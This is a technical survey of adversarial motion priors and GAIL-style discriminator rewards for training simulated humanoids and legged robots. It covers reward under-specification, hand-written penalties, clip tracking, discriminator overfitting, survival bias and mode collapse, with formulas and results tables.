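# Adversarial motion priors as a guard against unnatural humanoid movement

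## Task rewards, unnatural movement and human motion data

An adversarial motion prior is a reward for moving naturally. While a simulated character or a robot learns a task, such as walking to a target, it earns one score for the task and another for how closely its movement resembles recordings of people or animals. The second score comes from a neural network that learns, during the same training, to tell the character's movement from the recordings. Characters trained on the task score alone tend to succeed by flailing, lunging or vibrating, which was a problem for both animators and roboticists. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for computer animation, and roboticists adopted it within a year.

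### A humanoid, a policy and a task reward

The body in these experiments is a set of rigid links connected by joints. The humanoid in *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), for example, has 13 links, weighs 45 kg and has 34 degrees of freedom, or independent ways it can move. A physics engine, a program that computes forces, contacts and the resulting motion, advances the body in small steps, in this case 1,200 per simulated second.

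A policy controls the body. It is a neural network that takes in the current state (the positions, rotations and velocities of the links) together with a goal, and puts out an action, usually about thirty times a second. In most of this work the action is a target angle for each joint. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller at the joint then behaves like a damped spring and turns the target into a torque:

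$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot q$ is its velocity, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. A target far from the current angle produces a large torque, and one that flips between two angles at every decision makes the limb vibrate.

The policy learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. After each action the environment gives a reward $r_t$, and the training algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to a higher total than expected. That total is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ of at most 1. Training maximises its expected value:

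$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

A task reward is a reward for what the character should achieve. For walking to a target, Peng and colleagues used this one in 2021:

$$r_t = 0.7\exp\left(-0.5\,\|x^* - x_t^{\text{root}}\|^2\right) + 0.3\exp\left(-\max(0,\; v^* - d_t^*\cdot \dot x_t^{\text{com}})^2\right)$$

The first term grows as the pelvis, $x^{\text{root}}$, nears the target $x^*$. The second compares the speed of the centre of mass in the target's direction, $d^*$, with a minimum $v^*$ of 1 m/s. Two metres from the target, a character approaching at 1 m/s earns about 0.39 per step, and one standing still earns about 0.21.

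The formula has no terms for the arms, knees, contact forces or effort. Any two movements that carry the pelvis and the centre of mass along the same path at the same speed earn the same reward. The formula also has no penalty for exceeding 1 m/s, and a character that arrives early spends more of the episode receiving the large first term. A headlong lunge can therefore earn more reward than a walk, provided the character stays on its feet.

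Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained a 28-degree-of-freedom humanoid on obstacle courses with little guidance. The reward was mostly forward speed, plus a bonus for every step without a fall and small penalties for torque and for straying from the middle of the track. They hoped that varied terrain would produce good movement by itself, and two simpler bodies, a walker confined to a plane and a quadruped, did learn robust skills with little variation between runs. The humanoid was harder to train. They describe it as "prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification", and its gaits differed widely between runs that changed only the random seed.

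Some of those differences came with slower learning or a lower final score, which suggests that training had got stuck, but others did not. Odd gaits that score as well as any other are the main difficulty, since more training will not remove them. Heess and colleagues did obtain several good-looking agents for every terrain, but they could not have identified them from the reward alone.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, call a reward of this kind under-specified. They write that a legged robot rewarded for forward velocity will often flail its limbs or strike the ground hard to move forward. Their simulated robot dog, trained only to follow a commanded velocity, vibrated its feet against the floor. It followed the command accurately but used several times as much energy as the alternatives.

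Unnatural movements can score well in simulation because it leaves out consequences that discourage them in animals, such as pain. Simulated motors also do not overheat. Flailing an arm carries no penalty and may even help with balance, a hard stamp gives a strong push, and rapid vibration can turn small errors in the simulated contact into forward motion.

### Three complaints about unnatural movement

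People who call a learned movement unnatural may mean that it exploits errors in the simulator, that a real robot could not perform it safely, or only that it does not look human. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines gaming as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, so whether any of these counts as gaming depends on what the designer intended.

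Movement that exploits simulator errors is easy to classify as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a briefing from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions robots that wiggle up walls. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so exploiting unintended false physics is gaming even when the reward formula is faultless.

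Unsafe movement counts as gaming the reward whenever the designer intends to build the robot. The robot dog's vibration needed torques and motor speeds that would have endangered a real machine, and Escontrela and colleagues never ran that policy on one. For an animator, the same movement might be ugly but would break nothing. Unsafe movement often also exploits errors in the simulator, as the vibration did by relying on inaccurate contact physics, but even a perfectly accurate simulator would allow a stamp hard enough to crack a gearbox.

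Whether movement that works and is safe but looks wrong counts as gaming the reward is disputable. In a 2018 experiment by Peng and colleagues, a humanoid had to hit a target a few metres away with a ball. Trained on the task reward alone, it ran at the target with the ball instead of throwing it, and succeeded in 93% of trials. A policy that also had to imitate a baseball pitch succeeded in 75%. The running policy is better if the aim was to get the ball to the target, but it is clearly gaming the reward if the aim was a throw, and the reward does not specify which aim was intended. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that undesirable loopholes and welcome new solutions lie on a spectrum, and they know of no objective way to tell them apart.

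Human likeness can matter even in a machine. Peng and colleagues argued in 2021 that natural motions implicitly encode safety and energy efficiency, so nobody has to specify them explicitly. But this holds only to the extent that the machine resembles a person. The simulated Atlas robot in the 2018 experiments weighs almost four times as much as the humanoid, and policies trained for the humanoid failed completely on it. A gait that is energy-efficient for a human body may not be for Atlas. On balance, it seems right to call unhuman movement reward gaming only when the manner of moving is part of the task, as in animation, and otherwise to treat it as a warning sign.

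### Penalties written by hand

The obvious way to fix unnatural movement is to add reward terms for what the task reward leaves out. Escontrela and colleagues compared their method with a reward by Rudin and colleagues that has 13 such style terms. These include penalties on torque, joint acceleration, vertical velocity, collisions, large contact forces and abrupt changes of action. Someone had to find a weight for each term, and the weights range from 10 for exceeding a joint limit to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration.

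Penalties of this kind remain common. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) penalises landing forces above 1,100 newtons, and vertical foot speeds above 1.5 m/s within ten centimetres of the ground. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) separately penalises bouncing and having both feet in the air. A good penalty blocks only the fault it was designed for, so each new fault needs another penalty. For example, *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) includes a term for a degenerate behaviour that appeared only when the robot was commanded to walk backwards.

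Energy and symmetry are the more principled candidates, since healthy walking in general is symmetric and uses little energy. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, tried to get natural gaits from these two alone. They observed that most researchers already penalised energy, but weighted the penalty so lightly, for fear of spoiling the main task, that it hardly restrained the torques. A higher weight can discourage walking altogether. In the walk-to-target task, a character five metres away gains only about 0.19 per step by walking at 1 m/s instead of standing. If the added energy penalty exceeds that gain, standing still is the better choice until the policy has found the larger reward near the target. In practice, without extra help, Yu and colleagues' characters typically learned to stand still or to fall slowly.

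Their extra help was a curriculum. Invisible springs at the pelvis held the character upright and pushed it forward at first, then weakened step by step until it walked unaided. For symmetry they added a training loss that compares the policy's action in each state with the mirror image of its action in the mirrored state:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = \sum_i \left\|\pi(s_i) - \Psi_a\big(\pi(\Psi_o(s_i))\big)\right\|^2$$

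where $\Psi_o$ and $\Psi_a$ swap left and right in states and actions. The results were far closer to human gaits than those of plain reinforcement learning. Still, the walking humanoid let its arms hang with little swing. Low energy and symmetry narrow the choice of gaits without singling out the human one, and symmetry is no use at all for a punch or a throw.

Practitioners complain most about tuning the reward weights. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, note that testing a single weight can take hours to days of training, that a weight's effect is hard to foresee, and that conflicting terms can produce a robot that saves energy by walking unstably. They replaced the energy term in the reward with a constraint that sets a physical limit, so the policy maximises its return among gaits that stay under that limit. On a child-sized humanoid, this method used 2.3 times less energy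 than ordinary reward shaping.

Penalties can still work well, though. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but they used fewer than 10, including terms for foot height, an upright torso, a default pose and smooth actions. This produced robust walking on two real robots, which they describe as natural. They also say they were not trying to enforce a particular style, and a short list of penalties offers little to a designer who wants one.

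### Tracking a recorded clip

The other old remedy is to give the character examples of movement to imitate. Motion capture records an actor's movement, typically with cameras that follow markers on the body, and software converts the recording into a clip, which is a sequence of poses. Researchers call a collection of these clips, or of hand-animated ones, reference data. The clips contain no muscle forces, so the policy still has to find actions that reproduce the poses.

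The clips also have to be adapted to the new body, a step called retargeting. In 2018, Peng and colleagues simply copied the humanoid's joint rotations to the Atlas model. Escontrela and colleagues started from points tracked on a German Shepherd, used inverse kinematics to find the robot joint angles that would produce the matching body positions, and computed velocities from the differences between frames. Retargeting errors carry over into training. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) compared several methods and found that all could support successful policies for a wide variety of motions, but that feet sunk into the ground, limbs passing through the body and sudden jumps in joint angles made learning much harder. According to *OmniRetarget* (2025), many of the ad hoc penalties in earlier tracking work were added to compensate for such faults, and five reward terms are enough when the clips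 are clean.

DeepMimic is the standard example of tracking. At every step it compares the character with one particular frame of the clip:

$$r_t = 0.7\,r_t^I + 0.3\,r_t^G, \qquad r_t^I = 0.65\,r_t^p + 0.1\,r_t^v + 0.15\,r_t^e + 0.1\,r_t^c$$

The task reward is $r^G$. The imitation reward $r^I$ combines several parts, which measure how closely the character matches the clip in joint rotations, joint velocities, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass. Each part is an exponential that equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. For example, the rotation part is $\exp(-2\sum_j \|\hat q_t^j \ominus q_t^j\|^2)$, which sums the squared angles between the clip's joints and the character's. A phase variable that runs from 0 to 1 keeps the policy in step with the clip.

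With this reward, the humanoid learned walks, cartwheels, spinkicks and backflips. Peng and colleagues call these motions nearly indistinguishable from the recordings when nothing disturbs the humanoid. Imitating the clip can also help with the task. When the humanoid had to kick a target, it succeeded 55% of the time after training on the task reward alone, 19% on imitation alone, and 99% on both.

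Policies trained to track a motion clip could still exploit the reward. To prevent this, it was essential to start each episode at a random point in the clip and end it as soon as the torso or head touched the ground. Without early termination, some characters fell over and imitated the motion lying down. Without random starts, the backflip policy stayed upright and learned only a small backward hop, yet its normalised return on the hand-made similarity measure was 0.730, close to the full method's 0.791.

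The larger drawback of tracking is rigidity. The phase advances at a fixed rate, so the character cannot take extra time to recover from a push. A forward-walking clip fits the walk-to-target task until the target lies behind the character, when the character needs a turning clip and a rule for choosing between the two. DeepMimic could score the character against whichever of five walking and turning clips fitted best, but with very different clips, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy might imitate only some of them. Larger collections needed a motion planner, a separate program that picks the clip to follow at each moment, and people to label and organise the clips. Tracking also does not always replace penalties. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) combines a DeepMimic-style reward with terms for joint limits, smoothness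 and self-collision.

Peng and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that designers usually want a character to move in the general manner of a set of recordings, which they call a style, and often don't need it to copy an exact clip. They noted that the recordings cover only a few situations, so the character will have to depart from them to do anything useful. To score style, they used a discriminator, a network trained to tell reference motion from the policy's motion without aligning either with a particular frame.

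## The first discriminators trained on movement, 2016 to 2020

The idea of taking a reward from a discriminator comes from imitation learning, where a policy has to reproduce an expert's behaviour from recorded examples without a task reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). Other researchers applied it to motion capture a year later, and over the next few years they found several ways such a reward can fail.

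### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors then lead the policy into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, and the errors compound. GAIL instead lets the policy act in simulation and scores its behaviour with a method adapted from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones.

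The discriminator $D$ takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and puts out a number between 0 and 1. In most later work, and here, a value near 1 means that the pair looks like the expert's. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, which changes nothing else.) Training minimises an ordinary classification loss:

$$L(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

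The first term penalises low outputs on the expert's pairs, and the second penalises high outputs on the policy's. The policy's reward is

$$r(s,a) = -\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)$$

This is close to 0 when the discriminator confidently assigns a pair to the policy, and grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1.

In each round of training, the current policy acts in the simulator. The discriminator takes a gradient step on the new data and the expert's data, and then the reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using the updated discriminator's rewards. The algorithm limits how much each update can change the policy because the estimates are noisy. The reward for a given movement changes from round to round, and a high reward may fall once the policy produces that movement often.

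Ho and Ermon describe the goal in terms of the occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

which is how often the policy passes through each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so a policy that matches the expert's measure behaves exactly like the expert. For any given policy, the best possible discriminator and the reward it gives are

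$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}, \qquad r(s,a) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right)$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's measure. Something that the expert and the policy do equally often earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Something the expert does twice as often earns 1.10, and something the expert never does earns 0. Ho and Ermon proved that a policy trained against the best discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two measures, a quantity that is zero only when they are identical. This is what distribution matching means: the policy should produce the same mix of behaviour in the same proportions, but it need not follow any recording frame by frame.

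However, a policy that matched the recordings exactly would be useless, because it could never enter an unrecorded state, and a few trajectories cover almost none of the possible states. GAIL relies on the discriminator network to generalise from the recorded states to similar ones, and most of the later problems come from how it generalises.

On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert's score with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of it. But the expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the score was the task reward it had been trained on. The experiment showed that GAIL could imitate an expert controlling a complicated body, but it did not measure whether the humanoid moved like a person.

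### Motion capture without actions

Motion clips contain poses but no actions, so they cannot supply GAIL's state-action pairs. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) showed that the discriminator does not need actions. If every joint has a motor and the simulator is deterministic, two successive states determine the action that connects them. Adding actions brought no benefit on a two-legged walker confined to a plane. Actions can even mislead when the recorded body differs from the simulated one, since the same torque moves a heavier leg less.

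A single pose does not give the discriminator enough information, though, because someone walking forwards passes through much the same poses as someone walking backwards. A character that rocked between two such poses could match the recorded poses without taking a step. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) pointed out that matching single states may fail on cyclic movements. They gave the discriminator a state transition, $D(s, s')$, and left the loss otherwise unchanged. In simulated pendulum, hopping and walking tasks, this did about as well as GAIL, which also used the actions. Velocities provide some of the same information as transitions, and Merel and colleagues included them among their discriminator's inputs.

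Merel and colleagues built a humanoid with 56 actuated joint angles and trained it on less than 30 seconds of recorded walking. At first they gave the discriminator everything the policy received, including all the joint angles. The arms moved jerkily, and so did the legs, to a lesser extent. They blamed this on noise in the recordings and on movements the simulated body could not physically make. They then restricted the discriminator to the body's velocity, its rate of rotation and the positions of the feet, hands and head relative to the pelvis, and the walking improved greatly.

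A discriminator given too many inputs can penalise differences that the policy has no means of removing, while one given too few cannot detect some faults. For example, if its inputs include the position of the hand but not the angle of the elbow, the elbow could in principle take any angle that left the hand in the right place.

The same method produced a "drunk" walk and a "chicken" walk from single clips of about ten seconds, though it did not work for every clip. Merel and colleagues also taught the humanoid to get up from the floor, supplementing the discriminator's reward with a small one for having the head at standing height. In many runs the humanoid learned to get up reliably, but in some of these it then fell over and got up again in a loop. This was probably because the clips showed people getting up, so each repetition produced more movement that resembled the clips. It is an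 early case of a policy exploiting a style reward, here by repeating the movement the researchers had asked for. They had no objective measure of quality and judged the results by eye.

### Limiting what the discriminator can learn

A discriminator can be too good to help the policy learn. If it separates the policy's movement from the reference movement almost perfectly, everything the policy does gets a reward close to 0, and a slightly better movement gets hardly more than a worse one. The 2025 review *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* still lists this as a key challenge, especially early in training, when the policy's movement is far from the reference data.

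Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited the information that reaches the discriminator's decision. An encoder first turns the state into a random code $z$ of 128 numbers, and the discriminator classifies the code. The training loss gains a constraint,

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(E(z\mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)\right] \le I_c$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) puts an upper bound on how much the code reveals about the state. Telling two equally likely classes apart without error takes one bit of information. The limit $I_c = 0.5$ is below that, so the codes for reference and policy motion must overlap, and the reward rises gradually as the movement improves. Training adjusts the weight on the constraint automatically. With a fixed weight, too small a value gave the same results as GAIL, and a large one sped up early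 learning but led to a worse final policy.

Peng and colleagues tested this on the DeepMimic humanoid, with one clip per skill. The errors below are average differences in joint rotation from the clip, in radians. Once the character's torso touched the ground, the error was set to $\pi$ for the rest of the episode, so the larger errors partly reflect falls. The gradient penalty is a training term that keeps the discriminator's output flat around reference data.

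| Skill | Design of Merel and colleagues | GAIL | Bottleneck | Bottleneck and gradient penalty | DeepMimic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 1.33 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 2.61 | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spinkick | 1.82 | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck more than halved GAIL's error on every skill except running, where the error was already small. With the gradient penalty, it also beat the hand-written reward on the dance and the run, but it was less accurate on the three acrobatic skills. The method replaced DeepMimic's formula for similarity but still kept the movement synchronised with the clip, because the state included a phase variable and the discriminator's weights changed with the phase.

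In a harder test, the discriminator received only small images of a running character. GAIL learned the run with the bottleneck but failed without it. Peng and colleagues mapped which pixels affected each discriminator's output. The influential pixels formed coherent patches around the character with the bottleneck and were less structured without it, which suggests that the ordinary discriminator relied partly on things other than the movement.

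### Discriminator overfitting

A discriminator overfits when it separates reference motion from policy motion using features that do not generalise or are unrelated to natural movement. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this becomes more likely as the policy improves. At the start of training, the policy behaves so badly that relevant features are enough to identify it. Later, those features become less informative, and the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant ones, such as the lighting. The reward then stops reflecting the quality of the behaviour, and the policy can get worse.

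Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to imitate 100 human demonstrations from camera images. An episode lasted 200 steps, with one point for every step on which the task was complete. On a simple block-lifting task, an improved version of GAIL scored about 165. When they added two irrelevant blocks to the table, the score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise the policy's episodes from the layout of the table, whatever the arm did.

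Two checks support this explanation. The same method did much better when training episodes started from block layouts copied from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use the layout to tell the policy's episodes from the demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues also showed the discriminator 25 new human demonstrations, and it classified them as the policy's, while its outputs for the original 100 approached 1.

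Their remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode, in which neither the human nor the policy has done anything relevant yet. Any feature that separates these frames must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of them correctly, training reverses its objective on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\left[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E, \hat s_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\right] G(\hat s_E, \hat s_A)$$

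Here $G$ is the usual objective, which the discriminator maximises. The symbols $s_E$ and $s_A$ denote ordinary frames from the expert and the agent, and the hats mark early frames. This version scored about 180 with the extra blocks, but only about 10 without random distortions of the images, such as cropping and changes of brightness.

The remedy would be difficult to apply to humanoid movement because a walking clip has no opening frames without walking, but the problem still arises. A discriminator that receives joint positions cannot memorise a table, but Żołna and colleagues note that motion capture differs systematically from simulated movement and that a discriminator could wrongly classify movement as expert because of this difference. For example, the feet in Merel and colleagues' clips sometimes floated above the floor or sank into it, which no simulated policy can copy.

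Training curves may not reveal that a discriminator is rewarding the wrong thing. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a GAIL policy learned to play a table game in which a peg strikes a ball. The discriminator was right 55 to 60% of the time and its loss was stable at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. Such values normally suggest that the policy has become hard to distinguish from the expert, but this policy played poorly. Probing the discriminator showed that its output fell steadily as the peg got farther from the ball, so it rewarded staying close, which good players do but which isn't enough to play well.

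Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, explain the danger in causal terms. If irrelevant features are the easiest way to estimate the ratio between expert and policy behaviour, the discriminator will use them and the policy will then optimise for them. The policy may reach states that match the expert on those features without behaving meaningfully. They compare this to reward hacking, but acknowledge that the link is not yet established. Their account also suggests a problem for motion capture, because leaving out the actions creates another source of spurious correlations.

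They proposed to keep only features whose relation to the label is stable across settings, which for motion data might be different actors or recording sessions. For each setting $e$, they added a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

$$\lambda\left\|\nabla_w\,\mathcal{L}^e(w \cdot f)\big|_{w=1}\right\|^2$$

where $f$ is the discriminator's raw output. The penalty is zero if rescaling that output would not improve the loss in any setting, which is unlikely for a feature that predicts well in one setting and badly in another. On a simulated four-legged body, it raised GAIL's average return from 2,163 to 4,291, against 3,292 with a gradient penalty. The gains were not universal. With a different learning algorithm, the gradient penalty did better on a running body, by 4,118 to 2,788, and in one version of a simple navigation task GAIL did best with no penalty at all. The results also varied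 widely between runs, and none of the bodies was a humanoid.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest evidence on such remedies in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Regularising the discriminator mattered only on the harder tasks, which included the humanoid. Standard techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, often did as well as gradient penalties designed for adversarial training. The discriminator's best learning rate could be a hundred or more times lower than the policy's. Leaving actions out of the discriminator's input reduced performance only slightly.

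Orsini and colleagues also found that results with demonstrations from trained policies poorly predicted results with human demonstrations. Their human demonstrations all showed hand tasks, such as opening a door, while their humanoid learned from a trained policy's demonstrations. Their advice on regularisation is therefore only indirect evidence of what works with motion capture.

### Rewards for staying alive

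The reward $-\log(1-D)$ has another flaw, which does not depend on what the discriminator has learned. It is never negative, so longer episodes earn more. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input. Without any information about the expert, the policy learned to keep a one-legged hopping robot upright, because episodes ended when it fell. It reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavioural cloning did.

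The alternative reward $\log D$ is never positive, so it encourages the policy to end the episode early. Suppose the discriminator always outputs 0.5, the discount factor is 0.99 and the policy acts 30 times a second. With $-\log(1-D)$, staying up for ten seconds (300 steps) gives a return of about 66, and falling after 50 steps gives about 27. With $\log D$ the returns are about −66 and −27, so the policy does better by falling early. A third version, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily identifies the policy, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the policy again learns to end the episode early.

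Rewarding a policy for surviving is harmless if the task is to stay upright but harmful if the task is to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each route, so the best discriminator gives it 0.5, which means a reward of 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's route but a quarter of the other policy's, so the discriminator gives it 2/3, which means a reward of 1.10. The step back gets no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44, so the policy does better by looping even against a perfect discriminator.

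This happens because the time after an episode ends implicitly counts as zero reward. Kostrikov and colleagues added an artificial state after the end of every episode, marked by an extra input, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it as for any other state. If the expert's episodes also end early, the discriminator now scores ending early as expert-like. On a task that required a robot arm to reach a block quickly, the uncorrected positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

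Orsini and colleagues confirmed the bias on a larger scale. On tasks with episodes of varying length, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards without the artificial state, and the advantage disappeared once they added it. This casts doubt on some earlier successes. Merel and colleagues had found that $-\log(1-D)$ worked better than $\log D$, but they ended walking episodes when the humanoid fell, so part of the benefit may have come from rewarding the humanoid for staying upright. Staying upright under a positive style reward therefore does not by itself show that the discriminator is good.

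### Mode collapse

A policy trained by distribution matching may reproduce only a few of the behaviours in the reference data, a failure known as mode collapse, although matching should reproduce them all. Suppose that half of the reference data is walking and half is hopping, and the policy only walks. Walking transitions are then twice as common in the policy's motion as in the reference data, so the best discriminator scores them 1/3 and each earns a reward of 0.41. A single good hop would earn a great deal because the policy never produces one. If the policy did both equally well and equally often, every transition would earn 0.69.

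To learn to hop, a policy that already walks has to go through clumsy half-hops that resemble neither walking nor hopping and receive almost no reward. Small changes to the policy are more likely to increase the reward by refining the walk, so it can go on walking indefinitely. Each step may look natural, so the fault is visible only when the policy's movement is compared with the whole set of clips.

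Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, called GAIL "inherently mode-seeking" after it failed to capture the variety of gaits they wanted from a two-legged walker and a humanoid. They trained a separate network to compress each demonstration into a code for its behaviour, then built a version of GAIL around these codes that retained many different gaits. Training on one clip per skill, as was done with the bottleneck, avoids most of the problem because each clip contains little variety.

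A policy can repeat a few safe patterns when the discriminator is given only short transitions. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) later used longer sequences of states, which make such repetition easier to detect. Longer sequences also make the discriminator stronger, which brings back the problem of rewards close to 0 under the usual classification loss. The 2022 method therefore used a Wasserstein loss, which scores movements on an open-ended scale instead of as probabilities and still gives the policy a useful signal when the discriminator is very accurate.

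## How an adversarial motion prior computes its reward

The adversarial motion prior of 2021 scores state transitions with a discriminator, as Torabi and colleagues had done, and adds a task reward. Peng and colleagues also dropped the phase variable, which had limited their own earlier discriminator to one clip per policy. At each step the policy earns

$$r_t = w^G\, r_t^G + w^S\, r_t^S$$

Here $r^G$ is the task reward, which depends on a goal such as the location of a target, $r^S$ is the style reward, and $w^G$ and $w^S$ are their weights. Both weights were 0.5 in all the task experiments. The style reward depends only on two successive states of the body, not on the goal. A designer can therefore use the same clips for a new task, or replace ordinary walking clips with clips of a zombie's shamble without changing the task reward.

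### What the discriminator receives

The discriminator receives only the features that a fixed function $\Phi$ extracts from the state. These are the velocity and rate of rotation of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. The coordinate frame moves with the character, with its origin at the pelvis, one axis pointing where the pelvis faces and another pointing up, so walking north and walking east produce the same numbers. $\Phi$ encodes each ball joint's rotation as two three-dimensional vectors because they change smoothly, whereas an angle can jump from 360 degrees to 0.

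The velocities help even though the discriminator also receives two successive poses. The policy acts 30 times a second, so the poses are only 33 milliseconds apart. Without velocities, a character that should have learned to roll held a fixed pose on the ground instead.

The features include nothing about the task or the surroundings, such as the target or the terrain. They also leave out joint torques and contact forces, which motion clips do not record.

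### From classification to reward

GAIL trains its discriminator with a logarithmic loss. Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that this gives an image generator too little to learn from, because the loss is almost flat for images that are already on the right side of the discriminator's boundary but still far from the real ones. They used squared errors instead. Peng and colleagues adopted their loss for motion:

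$$L(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[(D - 1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(D + 1)^2\right]$$

where $D$ is short for $D(\Phi(s), \Phi(s'))$. The output is now an unrestricted number instead of a probability. Training pulls it towards +1 on transitions from the reference data and towards −1 on the policy's. The style reward is

$$r^S = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right]$$

An output of 1 earns a reward of 1, an output of 0 earns 0.75, and an output of −1 or below earns nothing.

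The reward curve is steepest for bad movement. Raising the discriminator's output from −1 to −0.9 adds almost 0.10 to the reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.0025. GAIL's reward, by contrast, is nearly flat for bad movement and steepest for good movement. The squared reward is also flat when the output is below −1, but the loss discourages such outputs.

The reward also always lies between 0 and 1. GAIL's reward has no upper limit, so a single bad error by the discriminator could dominate the return. Here, discriminator outputs above 1 lower the reward again. Because the reward is never negative, it shares the bias towards long episodes that Kostrikov and colleagues described.

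### The best possible discriminator

What the reward measures becomes clearer if the discriminator is perfect. Take one particular transition, and let $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{policy}}$ be how common it is in the reference data and in the policy's motion. Its contribution to the loss is

$$p_{\text{data}}\,(D-1)^2 + p_{\text{policy}}\,(D+1)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}(D-1) + p_{\text{policy}}(D+1) = 0$, and therefore

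$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{data}} - p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{policy}}}, \qquad r^S = 1 - \left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{policy}}}\right)^2$$

The first formula is a special case of one that Mao and colleagues derived for arbitrary target values. The second follows by substitution. The table compares the result with GAIL's reward, which is $\log(1 + p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{policy}})$ for a perfect discriminator.

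| How common the transition is in the policy's motion | $D^*$ | AMP reward | GAIL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the data | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times as common as in the data | −0.82 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Twice as common | −0.33 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Equally common | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Half as common | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| A tenth as common | 0.82 | 0.99 | 2.40 |

A policy that imitates the data perfectly earns a style reward of 0.75 per step, not 1, because the discriminator's best output is then 0. A style reward of 0.9 during training means either that the movement is currently rarer in the policy's motion than in the data or that the discriminator has made an error.

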